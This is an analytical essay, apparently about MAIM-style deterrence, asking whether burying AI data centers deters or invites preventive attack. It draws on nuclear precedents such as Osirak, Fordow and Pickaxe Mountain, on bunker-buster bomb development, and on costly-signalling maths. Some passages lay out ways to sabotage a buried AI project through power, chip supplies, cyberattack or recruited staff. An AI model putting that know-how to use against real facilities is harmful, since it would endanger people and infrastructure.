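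Many of the attacks took place during wars that began for other reasons. Iranian aircraft hit Osirak days after Iraq invaded Iran, on their way home from another raid. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times. A government already at war has less to lose by attacking a nuclear plant.

The Allies' campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway was also part of a larger war. They thought the plant was the main bottleneck in Germany's bomb programme. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and the Germans lost only a few months of production to a bombing raid the following year. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water to safety by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. Moving something valuable to a safer place can expose it on the way, and this would also apply to AI chips being trucked to a bunker.

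### What the statistics measured

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically which conditions made states more likely to attack another state's nuclear facilities or seriously consider it. They assembled a new data set of all such cases between 1941 and 2000.

Their results indicate that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the government building the bomb was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign-policy interests. In a 2009 version of the paper, they also concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers.

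Fuhrmann and Kreps do not include hardening among the factors they report. In his survey, Fuhrmann discusses an attacker's chances of success, but he focuses on the attacker's military strength and the number of facilities it would have to destroy. Iraq and Syria each had one main bottleneck when Israel attacked them, whereas Iran had several. We can't tell from either work whether a buried plant is safer than an exposed one.

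The number of cases is small too. In Fuhrmann's survey, the attacks on countries without nuclear weapons come from only six pairings of attacker and target:

- the Allies against Germany
- Iran against Iraq
- Iraq against Iran
- Israel against Iraq
- Israel against Syria
- the United States, once with Britain, against Iraq

In at least seven other pairs of countries, one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear sites but did not do so. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union asked the United States for help with an attack on South Africa and did not get it.

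With so few cases, even the clearest results are imprecise. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. In a logistic regression, that would mean a history of violence multiplies the odds by about 17, with a margin of error from about 2 to more than 100. Rerunning the code also checks only the calculation, not the choice of cases.

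The finding about retaliation and condemnation is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own account of Kahuta, Yongbyon and al-Kibar, where fear of both seems to have mattered a great deal. Perhaps a government considers an attack only if it fears the other country's bomb, then decides whether to go ahead based on the likely consequences. That would fit the cases, though there are too few to be sure.

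Counting airstrikes also misses much of what states do to stop nuclear programmes. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* presents a data set of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 in which assassination is the most common method, followed by airstrikes, then sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones. Burying a site doesn't protect its scientists on their way to work. If burial leads an enemy to kill staff instead of bombing buildings, a count of bombed buildings will make burial look more effective than it is.

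### Iraq after Osirak

People who favour preventive strikes often cite Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a success. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, under international safeguards, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have used it to make "three, four, five bombs". Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq never got a bomb.

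Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. In this account, Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and secretly started one because of it. Losing the reactor also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

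Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid substantially delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If both are right, the reactor was only a minor threat, and Israel's attack on it helped to create a serious one.

A defender of the raid could answer that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb later anyway, and would then have had a working reactor to help him. Braut-Hegghammer's own evidence that Iraq had to take a slower route gives this some support. Iraq also still had no bomb when the 1991 war began, and that war badly damaged its programme. We can't know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, so the raid's total effect is uncertain, but the claim that the raid ended his nuclear ambitions looks wrong.

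The raid also made the programme harder to find. In 1981 Israel had one well-known reactor to hit. In 1991 American aircraft heavily damaged some of Iraq's nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and other sites escaped without being buried under a mountain, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. One uranium enrichment plant, at Zaafaraniyah, was still largely intact when the US Navy fired cruise missiles at it in 1993.

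*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, warns more generally that an attack can force a weapons programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. This doesn't always happen. Syria bulldozed what was left of al-Kibar, and no replacement has come to light. But Syria relied on North Korean help to build the reactor. A state with its own engineers and money could respond more as Iraq did, and any state able to build frontier AI would have plenty of both.

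### When states attack programmes they suspect

A government considering an attack usually doesn't know exactly what the other side is doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a formal model to show why this uncertainty can cause a war. In the model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons that will take time to arrive. If its rival could see the decision perfectly, peace would always hold, because the rival could deter the state from starting by threatening to attack as soon as it did. If the rival might miss the work, the state may be tempted to finish it secretly. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

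Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. They argue in an article that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had shaken the Bush administration's trust in its intelligence agencies. Officials thought an Iraqi bomb would be extremely harmful and that a war would do the United States fairly little harm, because it had won easily in 1991. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bomb would do the United States 100 units of harm and the war 5. If war would reliably prevent the bomb, the government would attack even if it thought there was only a 6% chance that Iraq would otherwise get one.

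North Korea actually had a nuclear weapons programme, but it could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. If the harm from a war were 60 instead of 5, the chance would have to be above 60%. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few good options against North Korea.

Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction, but this doesn't refute the theory, which allows for mistaken wars. David Lake, a political scientist, thinks the theory assumes both governments reasoned better than they did. He argues that American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programme, and that Saddam failed to work out how determined they were. Debs and Monteiro concede that their approach can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so harmful, which is a large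 gap because most of the case for war depended on that belief.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider a programme that the rival already knows about and ask when the rival will attack. Suppose country A has a new weapon and country B is trying to get it. Rearranged slightly, their condition for A to attack is:

[δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × (*S* − *C*) > 1 − *p* + *c*

Here *p* is A's chance of winning a war now, and *S* is how far that chance will fall once B has the weapon. *C* is the total cost of war to both sides and *c* is A's part of it, each as a share of what they are fighting over. λ is the chance that B will get the weapon in any one year, and δ is how much A values next year compared with this one.

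Suppose that A would win 90% of the time now but only 50% of the time once B has the weapon, that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and that δ is 0.9. A should attack if λ is above about 11%. If B progresses slowly and λ is only 5%, A does better to keep the peace. If each side would lose 0.2 or more by fighting, A never attacks, even if B is certain to get the weapon next year.

In practice λ usually rises as a programme advances, so A may put off war until B seems close, at the risk that B will finish early. Bas and Coe think this helps to explain the end of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe argue that the Americans hesitated partly because they expected the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, to take much longer than it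 did.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe find that a nuclear programme's progress, together with intelligence estimates of that progress, explains how most confrontations between a would-be nuclear power and a potential attacker turned out. If so, a history of conflict may indicate which countries are potential attackers, but not when they will attack.

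The two theories may both be right about secrecy, because its effect may depend on what the rival doesn't know. Debs and Monteiro find that poor information makes war more likely, and a rival that doesn't know whether a programme exists may attack because it is afraid of missing one. Bas and Coe find that a state can put off an attack by hiding its progress, and a rival that knows about the programme but not how far it has got may keep waiting because it never becomes sure that the weapon is close.

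Putting an AI project in a bunker could make an attack come later or sooner. The leading AI projects are publicly known, but a bunker could hide their progress, which might delay an attack. But a rival might suspect that the owner was secretly attempting a breakout inside, and that suspicion could make it attack sooner.

Neither model includes hardening. In Bas and Coe's model, A can wait because an attack will work just as well next year, as long as B doesn't have the weapon by then. If B's programme were about to move inside a mountain, A would lose this reason for waiting. The model is therefore compatible with the closing-window argument, but Bas and Coe's illustrative cases don't test that argument.

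In the earlier record, the best evidence that states strike before a target becomes harder to attack comes from reactors that were about to start up. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material over a wide area, which gives an attacker a strong reason to act before the reactor starts up. Israel bombed both Osirak and al-Kibar before they were operating, and its government gave this danger as a reason for the timing of the Osirak raid. But a reactor that is about to start up is also closer to producing plutonium, so Israel would have had reason to hurry even without the danger of fallout.

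No case in the table shows a state attacking to stop a site from being buried. Fordow, Krasnoyarsk and Fuling all began as secret projects, so rivals may have learned about the digging too late to do much about it. A bunker that used as much power as a city would be harder to build in secret.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments bury the nuclear sites they expect somebody to attack. Imagine 100 sites, of which 10 belong to countries with dangerous enemies. Each of those 10 has a 40% chance of being attacked if it is exposed and a 20% chance if it is buried. Each of the other 90 has a 1% chance. If governments bury only the 10 threatened sites, enemies will attack, on average, 20% of the buried sites and 1% of the exposed ones. Burial will appear to make an attack 20 times as likely, even though it halved the risk to the sites that were buried.

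Attackers also choose their targets, which can make burial look better than it is. Israel attacked exposed reactors in Iraq and Syria partly because it could destroy each in a single raid. But Iraq and Syria were much weaker than Israel, and neither was close to having a bomb. If these reactors had been inside mountains, Israel might have left them alone, or it might have found another way to stop them, as Horschig's data suggest states often do.

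A survey of attacks that governments made or considered may miss some of burial's successes, because it leaves out any site so well protected that no government bothered to plan an attack. It also leaves out any project that a government cancelled because it expected an attack. A better study would list all nuclear sites, record how well protected each one was every year, and compare countries that faced similar threats. It would also need to mark the years in which each site was being hardened, since those years matter for the closing-window argument. Even that study might not give a clear answer, because there have been so few attacks.

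A few conclusions don't depend on comparing attack rates. An exposed site can survive for years near an enemy able to destroy it, as Yongbyon did. Putting a site inside a mountain doesn't guarantee its safety against the strongest attackers. And if Braut-Hegghammer is right about Iraq, an attack can start the kind of secret weapons programme it was supposed to prevent.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

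Most of the states that carried out these attacks were much stronger than their targets, at least in the air. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict, finds that such conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger. It also concludes that a rising state's approach to equality with its rival isn't particularly dangerous, though scholars have long thought it was. This is mildly reassuring about the United States and China, which are much closer to equal than Israel and Syria were.

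Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors are less reassuring, because the United States and China fought each other in Korea and their interests conflict in many places. China is also an autocracy, which by their measure makes its programmes more likely targets than American ones. In Fuhrmann's survey, every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic. MAIM would need China to be willing to attack an American project, and such an attack has little precedent.

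Nuclear weapons have not always kept nuclear sites safe. Israel already had a nuclear arsenal when Iraq fired Scud missiles at its Dimona reactor in 1991, though the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor. Some American officials and commentators called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, while the two countries were fighting on their border.

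Still, neither superpower attacked, even though the Chinese plants were exposed, probably in large part because of the risk of nuclear war. But by 1969 China already had the bomb, so a Soviet attack could only have limited the growth of an existing arsenal. A government might accept a greater risk to attack an unfinished superintelligence project, because it might hope to prevent the threat from ever existing.

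## Does deeper burial lead to stronger bombs, and stronger bombs to deeper burial?

A bunker protects a project only from the weapons its rivals have. A rival that can't reach a buried site can try to build a bomb that can, and the owner can respond by digging deeper. If this continues, a closing window for attack may open again, so a rival that expects a better bomb has less reason to attack before the tunnels are finished. In the illustrative model of the closing window, waiting would be better than attacking at once if a new bomb restored an even chance of success and arrived before the breakout.

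### Heavier bombs

During the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi command bunkers were too deep for any conventional bomb the United States had, so Air Force engineers improvised the 4,400-pound GBU-28 from old gun barrels. Air Power Australia's *GBU 28* dates the decision to build it to 13 February and its first use to 27 February. The bomb was fairly cheap. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1997 budget request included $18.4 million for 161 of them, or about $114,000 each. The Air Force Research Laboratory later wrote that enemies "could no longer hide in hardened buried bunkers".

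This was too optimistic. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American bunker-busting bombs did not go deep enough or do enough damage, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* traces the much larger GBU-57 to that experience. The U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* says that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which includes the Pentagon's specialists in buried targets, began testing the bomb in 2004. DTRA's *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007) describes the first explosion in a test tunnel in March 2007.

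The GBU-57 weighs 30,000 pounds, nearly seven times as much as the GBU-28. It entered service in 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first batch of 30,000-pound bombs to Air Force* put the cost of developing it and ordering the first 20 at about $314 million.

While this work was going on, DTRA's director, James Tegnelia, told a Senate panel in March 2008 that "the defense is prevailing" in the contest between buried targets and American weapons, and that the weapons risked falling farther behind, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The agency had sent a team the previous August to inspect cave complexes that American forces had bombed in Afghanistan.

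The United States also had nuclear weapons for attacking buried targets. A nuclear weapon that explodes a few metres underground sends much more of its energy into the ground than one that explodes on the surface (Congressional Research Service, 2005), so a smaller bomb can destroy the same target. The B61-11, which entered service in 1997, replaced the much larger B53. Planners had kept the B53 for years despite known safety problems because no other weapon could threaten a few deep Soviet bunkers.

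But the B61-11 can't penetrate some kinds of ground, so the Bush administration wanted to study a stronger weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* puts the project's five-year budget at $484.7 million if it went ahead. Supporters argued that the United States needed the weapon to deter governments that sheltered their leaders and weapons underground. Opponents feared that it would make nuclear war more likely. No penetrator can go deep enough to contain its own fallout. Congress refused to fund the study in 2004, according to the American Institute of Physics, and dropped the money again the next year, according to Lewis's *NNSA Denies Axeing RNEP*.

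The planned successor to the GBU-57 may not go much deeper. Air Force Times (2025) reported a two-year prototype contract that September. TWZ's *Next Generation Penetrator Bomb Slated To Replace MOP Has Been Designated GBU-76* cites budget documents that list "equivalent or better" performance as the goal. Prototype work should end in September 2028, and the Air Force hasn't said when the bomb will enter service. The United States is also developing a new nuclear penetrator, because some sites are probably beyond the reach of any conventional bomb.

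### Tunnels in North Korea and Iran

North Korea was digging long before any of these bombs existed. American bombing had destroyed most of its cities in the Korean War, and in 1962 its government adopted a policy of fortifying the whole country. It has since put artillery, aircraft and arms factories underground.

South Korea wants to threaten North Korea's bunkers without nuclear weapons or heavy bombers. It has built the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile first shown in public in October 2024, with a warhead that is reported to weigh about eight tonnes and that hits much faster than a falling bomb. The bunkers help explain why South Korea wanted such a heavy warhead, but an agreement with the United States limited the weight of its warheads until 2017, when North Korea's sixth nuclear test led the two governments to drop the limit.

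Iran's best-protected nuclear site may be Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex in granite 2 kilometres south of Natanz. In 2020 a suspected Israeli saboteur wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran's nuclear chief then announced an underground replacement, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity at Pickaxe Mountain*. Fortune (2026) also attributes the decision to repeated sabotage at Natanz.

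Outside analysts estimate that the halls are 80 to 100 metres deep, based on the size of the heaps of excavated rock. But CSIS points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of rubble whether it slopes up or down.

In the months after the American strikes of June 2025, Iran finished a fence around the mountain and strengthened several entrances. The Jerusalem Post describes another rush to protect the site from air attack in mid-February 2026, about two weeks before the war resumed. Satellite radar detected more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Pictures showed new concrete and less rubble, so Iran was probably moving from digging to fitting out the interior. The work continued after 17 June, when Iran signed a memorandum promising to leave its nuclear programme as it was.

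Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, and doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying on 26 November that if the United States resumed large-scale attacks, it would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain.

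By July 2026, the United States had still not attacked Pickaxe Mountain. That month Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, wrote that an attack would require new stocks of penetrating bombs and proof of nuclear activity. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, thinks uncertainty protects the site better than granite does, because outsiders could not be sure what a strike had destroyed, and every strike would start another argument in Washington about whether it had worked.

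Iran is also digging at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Visible work began there in December 2025, and by late November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. One analyst told Cook that it could be a missile base.

### Why digging can go deeper

How deep a penetrating bomb goes depends mainly on the ground, the bomb's speed and its weight per square centimetre of cross-section. Doubling every dimension of a bomb makes it eight times as heavy but its cross-section only four times as large, so its weight per square centimetre doubles. At the same speed, the larger bomb goes roughly twice as deep.

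By this rule of thumb, the GBU-57 should go less than twice as deep as the GBU-28. A bomb that could go twice as deep as the GBU-57 would weigh about 240,000 pounds, far more than any bomber can carry.

More speed also helps, and the Air Force has considered adding a rocket to the GBU-57's successor. But a bomb that hits rock too fast breaks up. The shock of the explosion travels through rock and can do damage beyond the point where the bomb stops, but it weakens quickly with distance. An explosion needs about eight times as much energy to have the same effect twice as far away.

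Digging gets harder much more slowly. A tunnel into a mountainside gains cover as it goes in, so the owner can often add another 50 metres of rock overhead by extending it. Heat, water and the pressure of the rock eventually become serious problems, but the deepest gold mines go down nearly 4 kilometres. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, classify a hardened structure as deep once it has 20 metres of soil or rock above it. If the estimates are right, Pickaxe Mountain has at least four times that.

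Even a very deep site depends on the surface. Staff need air and food, machines need power and spare parts, and all of them give off heat, so the owner has to leave openings in the rock. CSIS puts Fordow at least 80 metres underground, deeper than the 60 or so metres the GBU-57 can reportedly penetrate, but the American bombs still did serious damage because the plant had openings. An attacker can also try to shut a site of any depth by blocking its entrances, which forces the owner to clear the rubble.

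### What the next step costs each side

Physics gives diggers an advantage over bomb designers, but past projects don't show that digging is quick. The GBU-57 took seven years to go from its first tests to service. Iran has been working on Pickaxe Mountain for six years and probably can't use it for enrichment yet.

Iran has not published what its tunnels cost, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two sides' spending. If we divide the $314 million evenly among the first 20 GBU-57s, the 14 that the United States dropped in June 2025 cost about $220 million. The Air Force planned about $107 million in contracts to develop the successor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's MOPs Crushed Iranian Nuclear Site. Now for a New Version*. These are small sums for the Pentagon. Bombs and aircraft are scarcer than money, since the stock of GBU-57s is limited and only the B-2 bomber,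 of which 19 remain, can use them in combat.

One bomb design can threaten every site it can reach, but a government has to dig each site separately. However, each bomb works only once, while a tunnel that survives can protect its contents for decades.

Small improvements to a buried site can take only days. In a briefing transcribed in DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), General Caine said that Iran tried to cover Fordow's ventilation shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. American planners noticed and accounted for the concrete, so it achieved little.

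### Is it a spiral?

Robert McNamara gave the best-known account of how such a spiral would work. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which, when one side builds up its forces or seems likely to, the other reacts, whatever either intends. His example was American planners in the early 1960s, who did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. They ordered more than the United States turned out to need, and the Soviet Union built more in response.

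In 1974 Wohlstetter objected that the evidence did not fit McNamara's theory, which suggested that Americans exaggerated the Soviet threat and overreacted to it. He showed that during the 1960s American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had usually been too low. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen while the Soviet Union was building up. He concluded that "race" was a poor description of two countries moving at different speeds, often for reasons of their own.

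The history of bunkers and bombs gives each of them some support:

| Step | What prompted it | A response to the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| GBU-28, 1991 | Iraqi bunkers too deep for existing bombs | Yes |
| B61-11, 1997 | Safety problems with the old bomb for Soviet bunkers | Partly |
| Nuclear earth penetrator, cancelled in 2005 | Bunkers in several countries | Yes, until Congress stopped it |
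| GBU-57, from 2004 | Poor results in Iraq in 2003 | Yes, but not to Fordow |
| Fordow, revealed in 2009 | Threats to attack Iran, by Iran's account | Yes, but not to a particular bomb |
| Later GBU-57 upgrades | Largely Fordow | Yes |
| Pickaxe Mountain, from 2020 | Sabotage at Natanz | Yes, but to sabotage |
| Stronger entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, 2025–26 | American and Israeli attacks | Almost certainly |
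| Hyunmoo-5 | North Korea's nuclear weapons and bunkers | Partly |
| GBU-76/B | Deep sites in several countries | Only in general terms |

Fordow can't have been the reason the GBU-57 programme began, but it probably influenced later versions of the bomb, including the fuse that the Air Force tested between 2020 and 2024. Caine's account makes the link look closer than it was. He said that a DTRA officer began studying Fordow in 2009, realised with a colleague that no American weapon could destroy it, and then worked with him and with industry to develop the GBU-57. But DTRA had been testing the bomb since 2004.

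Burial has clearly led to stronger bombs, but there is much less evidence that stronger bombs lead to deeper burial. Iran started building Pickaxe Mountain because of sabotage, though the designers presumably also considered the GBU-57 bomb, which had been in service for nine years. Pickaxe Mountain may not be deeper than Fordow, since the depth estimates overlap.

The table also doesn't show two rivals responding to each other. American engineers were responding to bunkers in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and Iran later faced a bomb developed in response to Iraqi bunkers. Congress cancelled the nuclear penetrator even though foreign governments were still digging. Fordow is the exception, because American specialists studied that mountain for more than 15 years and improved a bomb to attack it, and after the attack Iran strengthened the entrances to another mountain.

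### What would follow a buried data center

For AI projects, the contest between bombs and tunnels may be too slow to go through many rounds. If a new bomb takes seven years and a new mountain site at least six, there might be time for only one round even if superintelligence is ten years away. The United States has already built penetrating bombs, so a Chinese bunker would have to withstand them from the start. To attack an American bunker, China would first have to get a very heavy conventional weapon across an ocean.

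Rock would also protect a data center less well than it protected Iran's centrifuges. Fordow's centrifuges probably needed a few megawatts at most, a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 uses, so an attacker would probably start with the data center's power and cooling equipment outside the mountain. The owner could make the project more survivable without digging deeper tunnels by storing spare equipment, putting a power station underground or splitting the work among several smaller sites.

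Computer sabotage can destroy buried equipment without breaking through the rock. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz. But the July 2026 strike model predicts that after a few serious incidents, AI companies would disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks, limit what each developer knew and screen employees properly. Attackers would then have to look for another way in. Each round of attack and defense might take weeks instead of years, so McNamara's theory could fit computer security better than bunkers.

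A disconnected data center would still need new chips and replacement parts. A rival could tamper with them before delivery or refuse to sell them. The owner could inspect everything and keep large stocks, but stockpiled chips would soon be out of date because AI hardware improves so quickly. Making every component at home would take many years.

People may be the hardest part of a buried project to protect. States have often killed nuclear scientists, according to Horschig's data, but a rival might prefer to recruit an employee. Recruitment is much less likely to start a war, and the recruit could provide information and help with sabotage. The owner might respond by moving staff onto a guarded site and restricting their travel, though some of the best researchers would probably leave.

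By that stage the project would look increasingly like a military one. Bombing would speed this up if it drove the work into hardened, military-run facilities, as the strike-model paper warns. The government might also prioritize AI capabilities that could defeat the attacker, making the project more openly directed against it.

This is a forecast, since no government is known to have bombed a data center to stop an AI project. Iran's turn to Minzadehei and its work on Pickaxe Mountain after June 2025 give it some support. The United States and China could probably make such a move more easily, because their armed forces have long run secret underground sites.

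## Does burying a facility reveal an intention to break out?

The closing-window model held the rival's estimate of the likelihood of a breakout fixed while the owner dug. A real government would probably revise its estimate when it saw the tunnels. A state that spends several hundred billion dollars on a bunker must want something badly, and a suspicious rival may conclude that it wants a breakout. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what a peaceful state would have done in the same position.

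### When a cost carries information

A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intent because a state with other intentions would be unlikely to find it worthwhile. The theory comes largely from a question about hiring. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, and all applicants have reason to claim to be good workers. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer could learn anything about applicants' productivity from their qualifications.

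In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education costs the better workers half as much, counting effort as well as money. Suppose a degree costs the weaker workers 1.5 and the better workers 0.75, and the employer pays 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. A degree raises pay by 1, so only the better workers get one, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If a degree cost everyone the same amount, either everyone would get one (at 0.75) or nobody would (at 1.5), and the employer would learn nothing. A high cost is therefore not enough to make a signal informative. It must also cost less for the people it is supposed to identify, which is Spence's "critical assumption."

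He also points out that a student need not think of himself as signaling. Similarly, a government may bury its chips without meaning to send a message, but its rivals will look for one.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make their interests believable to other states. They can tie their hands, for example with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front on something like mobilizing troops. A bunker looks like a sunk cost, because the money is gone whatever the government does next. Building one is good evidence that a government cares about its AI project, but it doesn't show why. A bunker also protects against bombs, so a peaceful government has a reason to build one even if no other state is watching.

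### How much should a rival's estimate change?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states with advanced AI projects want a breakout. A rival should at first put the chance that a given state is one of them at 10%. If 60% of those 100 states bury their projects and 10% of the other 900 do, there will be 60 buried projects in states that want a breakout and 90 in states that don't. A rival that sees a state bury its project should then put the chance that it wants a breakout at 60 in 150, or 40%.

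Now suppose the peaceful states feel threatened and half of them bury their projects. There are still 60 buried breakout projects, but now 450 buried peaceful ones. The chance that a buried project is meant for breakout is 60 in 510, or about 12%, which is only slightly higher than the rival's estimate before any were buried.

In the closing-window model, if later strikes would be useless, an attack became worthwhile once the probability that the rival intended to break out reached 25%. The same tunnel would therefore justify an attack on a state that had no reason to feel threatened, but not on one that did.

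The calculation is easier to follow with odds:

odds after burial = odds before × (share of breakout states that bury ÷ share of other states that bury)

Raising the estimated chance of breakout from 10% to 25% triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. For burial to justify that increase, states that intend to break out would have to be three times as likely to bury a facility as other states. The expense of burial affects the estimate only if it discourages one group more than the other. If burial were so expensive that only 6% of breakout states and 1% of the others did it, seeing a state bury a facility would still raise the estimate from 10% to 40%.

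| Situation | Breakout states that bury | Other states that bury | Chance of breakout if a state buries | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful states feel safe | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| The same, but burial is very expensive | 6% | 1% | 40% | just under 10% |
| Peaceful states feel threatened | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Peaceful states feel threatened, and breakout states are in a hurry | 20% | 50% | 4% | 15% |

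These numbers are all invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on their exact values. Threats would presumably make breakout states more likely to dig as well, but even if 90% of them did, the estimate in the third row would be about 17%. The starting estimate matters more. A rival that already put the chance of a breakout at 30%, as in the original model, would attack in any of the first three situations. Burial would bring its estimate below 25% only in the last, to about 15%.

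So a government that threatens its rival's AI project makes the rival's protective measures less informative, and it may not realise this. Governments often think of their own threats as defensive, and one that did would expect a peaceful rival to stay above ground. If the rival buried its facility, the government would raise its estimate of the probability that the rival intended to break out to 40%, when the right figure was 12%, and it would attack. In the example, 450 of the 510 states it attacked would have been peaceful.

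Burying a facility is a more useful warning of a breakout if peaceful states believe the threat of attack doesn't apply to them. An owner that trusts its rival to strike only against a breakout has little need for a bunker unless it plans to break out. But this requires the owner to place a lot of trust in a rival that is preparing to bomb its data centers.

### What governments inferred from Fordow

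Iran's mountain plant at Fordow is the best test of this reasoning because governments on both sides explained themselves at length. On 25 September 2009, President Obama revealed the plant alongside French President Nicolas Sarkozy and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown. He called its "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

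American officials gave reporters the full argument the same day, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors were already watching Iran's plant at Natanz, so Iran could not make bomb material there without being noticed. If it wanted the option of a bomb, the obvious course was to build another plant in secret. Western intelligence agencies had spent several years looking for one. The plant they found was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to make commercial fuel but enough for a bomb or two a year.

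The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* compares the Qom plant, Fordow, with Natanz. Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges to fuel one power station, and Fordow would have had about an eighteenth as many. The *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* also stresses that Fordow was in a tunnel complex on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and states that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about it.

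American officials put surprisingly little weight on the digging itself, which would not have persuaded other countries on its own. One reporter asked why the United States hadn't exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant years earlier, before it was nearly finished. An official replied that at a very early stage "a facility like this could have multiple uses". He said American intelligence had pointed to an enrichment plant from the beginning, but the government waited until the construction matched the intelligence.

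### Iran's explanation

Iran replied that it had gone underground because other countries were threatening to bomb it. In letters quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran wrote that it had prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations as the threats increased. It said Natanz was one of the threatened targets, so the atomic energy organisation asked for one of these centers, where enrichment could continue after an attack, and received Fordow in the second half of 2007. Saeed Jalili, Iran's nuclear negotiator, had told a press conference much the same thing, according to BASIC's *Iran update*.

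When inspectors visited in October 2009, they found a plant that matched Iran's description, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran's dates were in more doubt, because satellite pictures showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had started in 2006. The IAEA asked Iran to clarify the plant's history and purpose. It also found that Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it, even if it made that decision as late as it claimed.

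Inter Press Service argued that the inspectors' report supported Iran's account. It may have, because Iran had said Fordow was one of several sites already built when it was assigned to enrichment. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismisses Iran's account as the latest in a series of disingenuous excuses for secrecy.

The two sides also disagreed about why Iran reported the plant on 21 September, four days before Obama's announcement. American officials thought Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret, though the American intelligence agencies wrote "We do not know" in the question-and-answer document. An article published by Common Dreams (2009) suggests instead that Iran was less afraid of an American attack than it had been in early 2007.

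### Who was right about Fordow?

American intelligence did not treat Fordow as proof that Iran was building a bomb. After the plant's disclosure, the agencies still judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and they thought civilians were in charge of the plant even though it was on a military base. They said Fordow did not in itself contradict their 2007 estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* explains that the estimate had counted covert enrichment work as part of a weapons programme, which makes the agencies' position a little strained, since Fordow looks like covert enrichment work.

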